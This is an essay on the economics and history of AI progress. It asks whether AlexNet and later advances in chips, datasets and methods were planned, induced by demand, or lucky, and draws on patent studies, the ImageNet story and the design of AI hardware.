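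Few researchers could have planned for the Kinect's launch, so it makes a good natural experiment. Florenta Teodoridis used it in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018) to study how cheaper technology changes who works with whom. She compared publications in motion sensing with those in other areas of computer science and electrical engineering, before and after the launch. Once the Kinect could do some of the work of a motion-sensing expert, teams found it easier to bring in specialists from other fields, often with the help of generalists who could connect the fields.

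Jeffrey Furman and Teodoridis used the same event in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (2020) to study how individual researchers' work changed. They measured how far each researcher had moved from earlier work, using software that identifies topics from the words in a paper. After the Kinect arrived, researchers published more papers, covered more varied subjects and moved further from their previous work. This held for people who already worked on motion sensing, but the effect was stronger for those who had never published on it. Cheap hardware had drawn outsiders into the field, as inducement predicts.

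New data also followed the Kinect's launch. A year later, in November 2011, Nathan Silberman and Rob Fergus of New York University presented indoor scenes they had filmed with a Kinect and labelled so that programs could learn to recognize the parts of a room.

The hardware reached these researchers by luck, since Microsoft had built it to compete with Nintendo's motion-controlled games, but their use of it was induced. The same may be true of the graphics chips that AI researchers took over from video games.

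### When demand isn't enough

Finkelstein left AIDS out of the vaccine study because government policy towards it kept changing, but an AIDS vaccine is a clear case of strong demand that went unmet for decades. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial began only a little later than that, in 1987.

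Governments and charities spent billions of dollars on the search for an HIV vaccine. The best result from a large trial came in Thailand in 2009, when a vaccine reduced infections by about 31%, too little for it to go into general use. Another large trial stopped in January 2023 because its vaccine didn't work. Demand had led to a trial within three years, but there was still no effective vaccine after nearly forty, because HIV mutates very quickly and nobody knew how to make a vaccine that would reliably produce antibodies against its many strains.

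Gas water heaters are a milder example. The relative price of gas rose 69% between 1973 and 1993, compared with 24% for electricity, yet only air conditioners showed a clear change in technology. Water heaters were much harder to make efficient. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10% added about 40% to the cost of a water heater, but only 4% to that of a room air conditioner.

Statistical studies also find that the state of knowledge affects invention. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*, found only one study, by F. M. Scherer, that tested demand and technological opportunity together. Demand predicted inventions in capital goods, such as machinery, better than in industrial materials. The predictions improved significantly with a measure of technological opportunity, meaning how much each industry had to build on.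 In Popp's 1999 draft, the typical yearly change in the usefulness of existing knowledge altered energy patenting by 6.8%, twice the effect of the typical change in prices.

### What carries over to AI

| Shock | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| War cuts off American cotton, 1861 (Hanlon) | Patents for handling Indian cotton roughly triple relative to others | Simple changes within a year; peak in 1863, with gins slightly later |
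| Energy prices rise after 1973 (Popp) | Share of patents rises 3.5% for each 10% rise in price | Half within 3.7 years; 90% within about 12 |
| Energy prices rise after 1973 (Newell and colleagues) | Prices explain 27–46% of gains in appliance efficiency | One to five years |
| Policies make vaccines more profitable, 1986–93 (Finkelstein) | Clinical trials rise 2.5-fold; no increase found in earlier research | About one year |
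| Baby boomers grow older (Acemoglu and Linn) | New drugs rise roughly in proportion to sales | Research responds 10–20 years ahead of demand |
| Kinect makes motion sensing cheap, 2010 (Furman and Teodoridis) | More papers, on more varied topics | One year to a labelled dataset; papers over the next few years |
| AIDS creates demand for a vaccine, 1984 | Many trials, but no effective vaccine by 2023 | Three years to the first American trial |

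People respond faster when more of the solution already exists, and this is the lesson most likely to apply to AI. They altered carding machines and began vaccine trials within about a year, but took two or three years to develop new gins. When computing gets cheaper, we should expect researchers to scale up old methods first. New datasets might take another year or two, since they require labour more than discovery. A method that depends on a new idea could take any length of time.

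With lags like those in Popp's study, about 31% of the response would come within two years, the window used earlier to define a coincidence. AI researchers may well respond faster, because they can try out a new program without retooling a factory or waiting for a regulator's approval.

The sizes of these responses are much less useful. These price changes were all far smaller than the fall in the cost of computing over several decades, and there is no reason to think that Popp's 3.5% would hold so far outside the range of the data. Even the direction of the cotton result may not apply to AI. American and Indian cotton were substitutes, with estimates of σ in Hanlon's paper from about 2 to more than 5.5. If AI's inputs are complements, Acemoglu's model predicts a shift in the opposite direction.

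How fast a response appears also depends on whether people expected the change. The cotton blockade and the Kinect were largely unexpected, but cheaper computing, like an ageing population, was easy to foresee, so researchers could start early, as Intel's customers did. A short gap between cheap hardware and a new dataset is therefore weak evidence that anyone responded quickly.

Most of these studies measure the average response across many inventions, so they are no better than Acemoglu's model at predicting when a particular invention will appear. Hanlon can show that the war roughly tripled patents of certain kinds, but not that any particular cotton gin would have appeared by 1863.

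## The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition: planned, induced or lucky?

To judge whether a particular breakthrough was planned, induced or lucky, we need to know who made each input, when, with whose money and for what purpose. We can't learn this from average responses, but most of it is on record for AlexNet, because its creators, their rivals and the people behind the chips and data have described what they were trying to do.

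AlexNet won the third ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. Teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, then ran the programs on new photographs. A program made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists every team's score.

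| Year | Teams | Winner's error | Next-best team's error | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | 33.6% | Support vector machine |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | 31.0% | Support vector machine |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 26.2% | Neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | 13.0% | Neural network |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | 7.3% | Neural network |

(The last two team counts include some that entered only other tasks, such as locating objects.) The second-best team in 2012 did slightly worse than the winner in 2011, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress that year. The first two winners had also led by wide margins, each more than five points, but AlexNet led by almost ten.

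The early winners used support vector machines, which learn a boundary between categories, on visual features that engineers had designed by hand. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that no team entered a deep neural network (one with many layers) in 2010 or 2011. It quotes Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the field, who recalled that most vision researchers had "largely forsaken" networks of AlexNet's type until 2012.

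### What each input was for

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a type that scans an image with small pattern detectors so that it can recognize an object wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima described a forerunner in 1980. In the late 1980s LeCun used backpropagation to train such networks to read handwritten digits, and he continued the work at Bell Labs. At one point his system read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet was much larger than LeCun's networks of the 1990s but similar in design. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable connections, while AlexNet had 60 million.

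But *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also describes two recent additions to the method. One was a simpler formula for each artificial neuron, which Hinton and a colleague had published in 2010. It let a small test network learn six times faster, and the team thought they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using the older formulas. The other was dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012. It switches off half the neurons in a layer at random during training, so that the network can't simply memorize its examples.

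Nvidia made its graphics chips for video games, but by the mid-2000s its chief executive, Jensen Huang, suspected that scientists could use them for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers run ordinary calculations on the chips. Before CUDA, they had to express each calculation as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia spent billions of dollars on the new design, and investors disliked it. The share price fell 70% by the end of 2008, though that year's financial crisis must explain part of the fall. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

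The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Li had already built a collection of 9,000 images and found that vision programs did better with larger and more varied sets. She wanted ImageNet to cover every kind of object that people commonly see, about 30,000 by one vision scientist's estimate. She used WordNet, a database of English words, for the categories. According to Princeton Engineering, Li learned of WordNet from Christiane Fellbaum, who had spent 20 years helping to build it, after the two became neighbours in 2007.

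Li planned to pay undergraduates to choose and label the pictures, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Then she heard about Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that Amazon had launched a couple of years earlier. With workers from around the world, the job took two years. Having three people check each of the 14 million images nearly exhausted the lab's money. Li released ImageNet in 2009, and the main vision conference gave it only a poster session.

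### The case for luck

Nobody made any of these inputs to serve the other two. Huang wasn't thinking about neural networks when Nvidia built CUDA, and Li wasn't thinking about neural networks or graphics chips. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, attribute progress in the field to the pursuit of "north stars", critical problems that can rally many researchers. Li's was object recognition, and she would have wanted the images for it regardless of which chips were available.

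All three inputs also met scepticism. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". In 2009 Hinton told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and then asked the company for a free one, but it refused. In a prologue they later added to their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks. These reactions suggest that there was no funding boom in neural networks before 2012 and that few people saw the inputs as complements.

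Mechanical Turk is the clearest piece of luck. At the undergraduates' pace, ImageNet would have been ready in about 2025. A richer laboratory could have hired more students, but Li's was already short of money.

Even so, the coincidence wasn't very unlikely. The core method had existed for two decades, so only the chips and the data had to arrive at about the same time. If major datasets appear at random, on average once a decade, the chance that one appears within two years of CUDA, before or after, is about 33%.

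### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes a kind of luck in which an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of the day, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example of an idea that lost is the programmable mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later, when they could use vacuum tubes, which were already common in radio and radar.

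Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules. That helped researchers who wanted to write down knowledge as rules, while those working on neural networks mostly had to use lower-level languages such as C++.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Training one mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers, which goes much faster on a chip that does many multiplications at once. Ordinary processors of the time did them more or less in sequence. A series of essays in the early 1980s argued that neural networks would need parallel hardware like this, and in the late 1980s and 1990s several groups tried to build special chips, but without a consumer market the chips were never profitable. Most AI researchers treated hardware as something they could not change, because developing a new chip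 was slow and expensive. Even now, it typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years.

This is strong evidence against the chips being an induced innovation. Researchers had recognized the need and tried to meet it, but there were too few of them to pay for the hardware. Millions of gamers then paid for similar hardware for unrelated reasons.

It is less clear that neural networks won for a reason other than merit. To show that, we would need an example of a better idea that lost because it ran badly on graphics chips, and researchers rarely test such ideas fairly. Hooker suggests capsule networks as a candidate. They are meant to recognize rotated objects better, and they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips, so nobody knows how good they would be on more suitable hardware.

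AlexNet's rivals could use graphics chips too. In 2011 a team from the University of Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on one and won the ImageNet contest's separate task of locating objects, but its error rate in naming them was still 31.0%. The chips were useful to both methods, but only the neural network brought a large improvement.

### Others were already close

The strongest argument against luck is that several groups were already training neural networks on graphics chips. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces the practice to Oh and Jung in 2004, before CUDA existed. Other groups followed in 2005. They had to translate their programs into drawing operations, and the gains in speed were modest. CUDA made the work much easier. Raina and colleagues trained deep networks on graphics chips in 2009, and Scherer and Behnke ran a convolutional network about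 a hundred times faster than on an ordinary processor.

In March 2010, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) at a Swiss laboratory reported in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that they had trained a plain network with 12 million connections using an old method, which they called "good old" backpropagation. The network misread only 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, beating every more elaborate method. Training took 115 hours on one graphics card, which was about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor and so saved about six months. The group concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". A Swiss government agency had funded the work under a project on filling in forms.

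By January 2011 the group had a fast, flexible program for convolutional networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, ran it on a computer with four graphics cards, two of them GTX 580s, the model on which AlexNet later trained. The group's networks won four image-recognition contests that year and did better than people in one of them, on traffic signs. Schmidhuber led the laboratory and has an interest in its reputation, but Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, also credits the laboratory with the four wins.

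These victories did not change computer vision, and Hsu's explanation is the size of the datasets. The Swiss group had made up for a shortage of digits by stretching and rotating the ones they had, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. That trick worked much less well for photographs of solid objects, which look different from each side. Fast chips and a good method could therefore solve handwriting recognition without ImageNet, but not the recognition of a thousand kinds of object. We should expect this if chips, methods and data are complements.

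Hinton's group had also started with a different problem, recognizing speech sounds. In an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), Hinton recalls that in 2009 two of his students got neural networks to do this slightly better than the existing technology. Google had put the method into Android phones by 2012. So within about three years of CUDA's release, groups in at least three countries had moved old methods onto the new chips. This was inducement, at roughly the speed that the studies of prices and patents would suggest.

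Cheap consumer computing was also a shared cause of the chips and the data. It gave Nvidia a mass market for game hardware, filled the web with photographs, and put Li in touch with thousands of workers. This makes it less surprising that both inputs appeared in the same decade, but it can't explain why they came two or three years apart rather than eight.

### How long would the result have been delayed?

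One way to estimate the delay if Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had never entered the contest is to ask when the older methods would have reached AlexNet's score. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend if the error rate was falling in a straight line, and four or six years ahead under two other assumptions about the trend's shape.

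These figures are based on only two earlier contests. If we include the second-best score from 2012, the older methods were improving by only one percentage point a year, and AlexNet was almost ten years ahead of them. Both estimates assume that nobody else would have tried a neural network, so they are roughly upper limits on AlexNet's lead.

Several other groups were well placed to attempt a similar result. The Swiss laboratory already had the program and the graphics cards, LeCun's group was still submitting papers on convolutional networks, and in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. AlexNet took only about a year from the decision to train on ImageNet. If each of these three groups had a 25% chance of a similar result in any given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 58% within a year and 82% within two. With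 an annual chance of only 10% each, it would be 27% within a year and 47% within two.

The 2013 contest supports the higher figure. Nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4%, and the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, so the chips, data and skills can't have been hard to obtain. But those teams had already seen that such networks worked. In the first three contests, only one of 21 entries was a deep neural network, even though the Swiss group could have entered in 2011. Many capable people evidently didn't think deep networks were worth trying.

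A delay of one or two years seems most likely. Each year's new cards would have made the experiment cheaper, and the success in speech recognition would have encouraged more people to try it on images. The first network might also have been only a little better than the support vector machines, with later ones improving on it.

### Six breakthroughs instead of one

One case can't show whether breakthroughs usually come from old methods and new data. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross on Edge, compares the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six well-known advances.

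| Breakthrough | Main algorithm | Age in years | Main dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Text from Google Web and News | 0 |
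| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | Wikipedia and other reference texts | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet contest images | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms behind breakthroughs are often "latent" in the literature until a good dataset reveals what they can do. If the algorithm and the dataset were equally likely to be newer, the dataset would be newer in all six cases only 1.6% of the time (½⁶).

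That figure depends on the choice of dates, and the essay dates algorithms and data differently. It dates each algorithm from an early ancestor, though the actual program used "a variant" of it. But it dates Watson's texts from their latest update, although Wikipedia had been online since 2001. If we dated datasets by their ancestors too, or algorithms by their latest versions, the gap would shrink.

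Two of the cases are especially sensitive to this. GoogLeNet built on AlexNet, which used dropout. If dropout is the key algorithm, it was two years old in 2014, and the contest images were four years old. If the key algorithm in DeepMind's Atari player is the version of Q-learning that the company combined with a deep network in 2013, it is the same age as the collection of games. With both changes, the dataset is newer than the algorithm in four cases, older in one and the same age in one. Leaving out the tie, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided 19% of the time.

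Another weakness is that Wissner-Gross chose the "most publicized" advances, which may not be typical. Many were public demonstrations, for which engineers tend to combine proven methods with fresh data. Nobody lists the large datasets that led to nothing, or the new algorithms that improved results on old data.

The table also leaves out hardware. Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM had built for chess, and Hooker cites chess as one of the few tasks for which a company would pay for special machines, because of the publicity. The lack of a collection of grandmaster games probably didn't delay Deep Blue. If the hardware arrived last in some of these cases, the data can't have been the bottleneck in those cases, even if it was new.

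Even perfect dates wouldn't show that the data was induced, because when inputs arrive at random and stay available, the oldest is often more than a decade older than the newest. The surprising part of the table is that the data came last every time, but that result also depends most on how one picks the dates.

Wissner-Gross ended the essay with a prediction that has partly come true. He thought that existing algorithms, running on existing hardware, might soon write at a human level and pass human examinations if someone trained them on the right data. Language models can now do both, but they needed far more computing power than anyone was using in 2016, and most use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

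### New data, or new uses for old data?

Jack Morris makes a similar argument about more recent progress in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025). Morris lists four breakthroughs and matches each to the source of data that it opened up:

- Deep neural networks made use of ImageNet.
- Transformers made use of the text of the web.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback made use of people's ratings of a model's answers.
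- Reasoning models made use of "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer automatically.

According to Morris, all the underlying methods arguably existed by the 1990s. If AlexNet had never appeared, another design might have learned from ImageNet just as well.

The two essays sound alike, but they imply that the inputs arrived in opposite orders. Wissner-Gross dates a dataset from when it became available, and Morris dates it from when someone first used it at scale. By Wissner-Gross's standard, ImageNet was the only new dataset on Morris's list. The web had been full of text for two decades before transformers, and compilers date from the 1950s. In those cases the data already existed, and a new method or cheaper computing made it useful. Together, the essays show that either the data or the means of using it can come first.

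Morris's best evidence that methods matter little is an experiment with state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Researchers spent about a year adjusting the design in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. The transformer was therefore plausibly replaceable. But they knew what score to aim for and that it was possible. Without that knowledge, the alternative might have taken much longer to find, and a substitute that comes five years late would still change when the inputs converge.

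### A verdict for each input

Most of the method already existed. Convolutional networks were invented before cheap chips and large datasets, so they weren't a response to either. The last adjustments, though, were responses to bottlenecks like those Rosenberg found in machine shops. With 1.2 million images to learn from, Krizhevsky and colleagues could train a network too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so they divided it between two. This cut the error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a smaller network on one card.

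For AI, the chips were luck, because gamers paid for them and Nvidia adapted them for other sciences. Their exact date mattered less than it would seem from the story of a convergence. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times slower on an earlier card, the GTX 285. At that speed AlexNet would have needed roughly 10 to 18 days, which would have been inconvenient but possible, if it had fitted in the memory. On a single ordinary processor, training would have taken more than a year. Suitable hardware therefore became available gradually from about 2009, and was already there when ImageNet appeared.

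The ImageNet dataset was partly induced. Li was responding to a shortage of examples that was holding back vision programs of every kind, not to the new chips, and the web and Mechanical Turk had just made the shortage affordable to fix. It was luck that the dataset was ready within three years of CUDA. ImageNet is also the strongest candidate for the last input to arrive, and Krizhevsky and colleagues call it the "essential missing ingredient" in the epilogue to their paper.

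Only the combination of neural networks, ImageNet and Nvidia's chips was planned. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and saw ImageNet as the chance to prove it. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who had already written a fast program for training convolutional networks on Nvidia's chips, to try it on ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent the next year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. If he had refused, someone else would probably have trained a similar network on ImageNet by 2014.

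## Since 2012: chips, datasets and methods built for one another

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers who wanted chips for neural networks were too few to pay for them. After 2012, some of the world's richest companies wanted them too. They ordered such chips, chose network designs that ran well on them, and later paid for data to train the networks.

### Chips for neural networks

Google engineers discussed putting special chips in their datacentres as early as 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). They dropped the idea because few programs could have used such chips, and those programs ran almost for free on spare capacity. In 2013 they estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that now recognized their speech would force Google to double its datacentres. The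 company rushed to make a chip for running trained networks, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics chip. It designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, about half the usual time.

This is one of the clearest cases of inducement in AI. The same company considered the same kind of chip twice, and changed its mind when a new method gave the chip a use. By then many chip designers had also stopped expecting large gains from general-purpose processors, but the forecast was specifically about neural networks.

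The TPU could do 65,536 multiplications at once, using 8-bit whole numbers. Trained networks usually tolerate such coarse rounding, and an 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. On average, the TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of the time. As in Rosenberg's machine shops, solving one problem exposed another. Four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested were now limited by the speed of memory.

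Nvidia took longer to develop Volta. When NVIDIA (2017) announced the design in May 2017, Jensen Huang said that thousands of engineers had worked on it for over three years to help meet deep learning's demand for processing power. They must have started by early 2014, less than two years after AlexNet. NVIDIA's *Volta Tensor Core GPU Achieves New AI Performance Milestones* names Google's TPU as another response to the same demand. Google kept the TPU secret until 2016, so the two companies probably decided separately to build circuits for multiplying matrices. If so, the chips were a case of multiple invention, which we would expect when a new use for hardware becomes obvious.

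Huang had a commercial reason to say that Volta was made for AI, but changes in the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips support his claim. Dally, Keckler and Kirk's *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* describes how Nvidia adapted the chips to its customers. In 2010 it greatly improved 64-bit arithmetic for scientists, who needed more digits. Because neural networks need fewer, Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, followed by 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

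Volta's main new feature was the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies two small grids of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third grid in one instruction. This saves energy because the chip handles fewer instructions for the same amount of arithmetic. According to *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2024), a chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction, 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. A tensor-core instruction has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic.

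### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* summarizes a 2023 talk in which Dally broke down a 1,000-fold gain over ten years in how fast a single Nvidia chip could run trained networks. Dally updated the figures in 2024.

| Source of the gain | Ten years to 2023 | Twelve years to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 12.5× |
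| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Larger chips | Not counted | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× (Dally rounds to 5,000×) |

Smaller transistors would have come anyway, because makers of phones and other computers wanted them, but they account for only 2.5× of the first total. The other 400× came from choices that suit neural networks. Dally said that the growth of language models had been "setting the pace" for the hardware industry.

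The totals overstate the chips' improvement, because they count an operation on 4-bit or 8-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers. A weather simulation that needs the extra digits gains nothing from the simpler formats. Skipping zeros also helps only when half of a network's numbers are zero in the right pattern. But these limits strengthen the case for induced innovation, since a general boom in computing would have helped the weather simulation too.

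The newest chips are more specialized still. Transformers use a step called attention, which scores how relevant each word is to every other word and then uses exponentials to turn the scores into proportions. Tensor cores don't calculate exponentials, so as the cores got faster, the exponentials threatened to become the bottleneck. NVIDIA therefore designed its Rubin chip to calculate them two to four times as fast as the original Blackwell chip did.

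In April 2026 Google announced separate TPUs for training models and for running them. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, create a lot of traffic between chips. Google rearranged the connections so that a message crosses at most seven links in a group of 1,024 chips, instead of 16. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* adds that Google sized the chip's fast memory to hold the data that a reasoning model stores about earlier words.

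These chips came out about a year and a half after the first reasoning model, but Google had started designing early, as Intel's customers did in the 1990s. Vahdat writes that the company foresaw rising demand for running models "several years ago", because hardware takes much longer to develop than software.

### Methods shaped by chips

Before the transformer, most language networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the previous one. This wasted chips that could do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google proposed the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), partly to remove this limit. During training, it processes all the words in a sentence in parallel, so a longer sentence doesn't need more sequential steps within each layer. They also chose one formula for attention over a similar one because fast code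 for multiplying matrices already existed.

Vaswani and colleagues name three earlier designs, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, that also aimed to reduce step-by-step calculation. Parallel chips had evidently made this an attractive problem. But the transformer also had an advantage that didn't depend on the chip. Its smaller version beat ConvS2S at translating English into German with about a third as many calculations in training.

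Nvidia's Volta chips and the transformer became public about a month apart, and they suited each other well because both teams were trying to get more out of matrix multiplication. The timing was a coincidence, since neither was a response to the other. Nvidia had started on Volta more than three years earlier, and Vaswani and colleagues trained their networks on the previous generation of Nvidia chips.

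Later methods depend on the details of particular chips. For a text of 10,000 words, attention produces a table of 100 million scores. The standard program writes this table to the chip's large, slow memory and reads it back. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao and colleagues showed how to get the same result with much less time spent moving numbers, by working through the table in pieces small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that these savings depend on the hardware. Fast memory differs in size between generations of chips, and the third version of FlashAttention gets part of its speed from 8-bit arithmetic that older Nvidia chips lack.

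*Mamba-3* (2026) gives a similar reason for changing a state-space model, the main alternative to a transformer. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte from memory. The earlier Mamba design did about 2.5 operations per byte when generating text, which left over 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The new version does more operations per byte, which improves the model without slowing it down.

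In these cases hardware was plentiful and people looked for ways to use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, faced a shortage. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with the links between neighbouring chips cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) of DeepSeek describe how the company trained a leading model on 2,048 of these chips. It avoided splitting individual layers between chips during training, because that would have needed constant traffic over the slower links. It also used a new schedule that let the chips calculate while messages were in transit.

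The export rules don't account for all of DeepSeek-V3's design. In most of its layers, the model has 256 specialized parts, called experts, and uses eight of them for each word or piece of a word, plus one that it always uses. DeepSeek limited each word to experts on at most four machines, which reduced traffic between machines. This limit helps because links within a machine are faster than links between machines. The difference is even larger on an unrestricted H100, so DeepSeek would have had reason to set the limit anyway.

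### The cost of leaving the usual hardware

DeepSeek also abandoned a promising method because of its chips, a small example of the hardware lottery. Zhao and colleagues tried a number format that stores logarithms, and in tests on models with about 7 billion connections it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. But Nvidia's chips had no circuits for converting numbers to and from the new format, and doing it in software could add 50–100% overhead.

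In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested more generally how well machine-learning software works when moved to different hardware. They took about 60 functions, including the 20 most used, from each of three popular machine-learning libraries and ran each function's standard tests on an Nvidia graphics chip and a Google TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the functions from PyTorch, a library that began at Facebook, failed at least some tests. Of the 43 PyTorch functions they could time on both chips, 35 ran more than ten times slower on the TPU, and one sorting function took 6,000 times as long. By contrast, 92% of the functions in JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, ran faster on the TPU.

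Popular functions fared no better than obscure ones, and a newer Nvidia chip didn't make the libraries more portable. Small tests probably exaggerate the slowdowns, because fixed delays matter less in a long training run. The software has also improved since 2023, and Google was previewing full support for PyTorch on TPUs by April 2026. Mince and colleagues showed that someone with an unusual idea may have to rewrite a lot of software before finding out whether it works. They counted functions rather than research ideas, so they couldn't measure how many good ideas people gave up.

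Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, engineers at Google DeepMind, describe the resulting loop in Computer Architecture Today. Chips suit certain methods, those methods become dominant, and companies then design chips even more closely around them. The case for this loop, they write, is that if everyone improves the same kind of machine, the gains add up and new ideas compete on more equal terms.

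Acemoglu's model helps explain why inducement can narrow the range of approaches researchers try. A chip and the method that runs on it are complements, so improving one encourages work on the other. But different pairs of chip and method are substitutes, so researchers can stay with whichever pair got ahead first, as they did with fossil fuels. The inputs then fit together better and better, while another combination that might have worked as well gets little attention.

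### From found data to bought data

Neural-network researchers created one useful dataset, CIFAR-10, themselves. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, trace it to a 2008 summer school of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Graduate students did most of the labelling, under Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair. With 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, the dataset was small enough for a personal computer to handle, so researchers could test designs on it before moving to a dataset as large as ImageNet. Souza and colleagues argue that AlexNet benefited from this.

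A study of 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that trained models on open labelled datasets found that those using CIFAR-10 were cited often in other papers early on and, later, cited more in patents. This doesn't show how much progress depended on CIFAR-10, because ambitious researchers may have chosen it simply to compare their results with everyone else's. But it suggests that a dataset can matter because it is small enough for the available hardware.

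Much of the text used to train large language models was first collected for other purposes. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small companies a copy of the web like those that search engines kept for themselves. Common Crawl had been collecting pages for over a decade when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. A filtered version of its data made up 60% of the training mix. Elbaz's family foundation provided nearly all of Common Crawl's funding until 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic each donated $250,000. The data was available before anyone needed it for large language models, and AI companies began to support Common Crawl only after it had proved useful.

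Companies soon wanted data that nobody had collected. To train GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own, and it released the resulting model in 2022. Such rankings had been of little use when models wrote mostly nonsense. Surge AI, one of the companies that now organize this work, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of a competitor, Scale AI, partly to hire Scale's chief executive to run Meta's AI research.

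The newest purchases are training environments, such as a copy of an online shop or a software project, with tasks for an AI system to attempt and a program that checks whether it succeeded. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Few people would have considered such a sum before automatic checking proved useful for training reasoning models.

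### Reasoning models

To train a reasoning model, a company has an existing language model attempt a problem many times. A program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. This method requires a capable base model, tasks with answers that a program can check, and an efficient way to generate many attempts.

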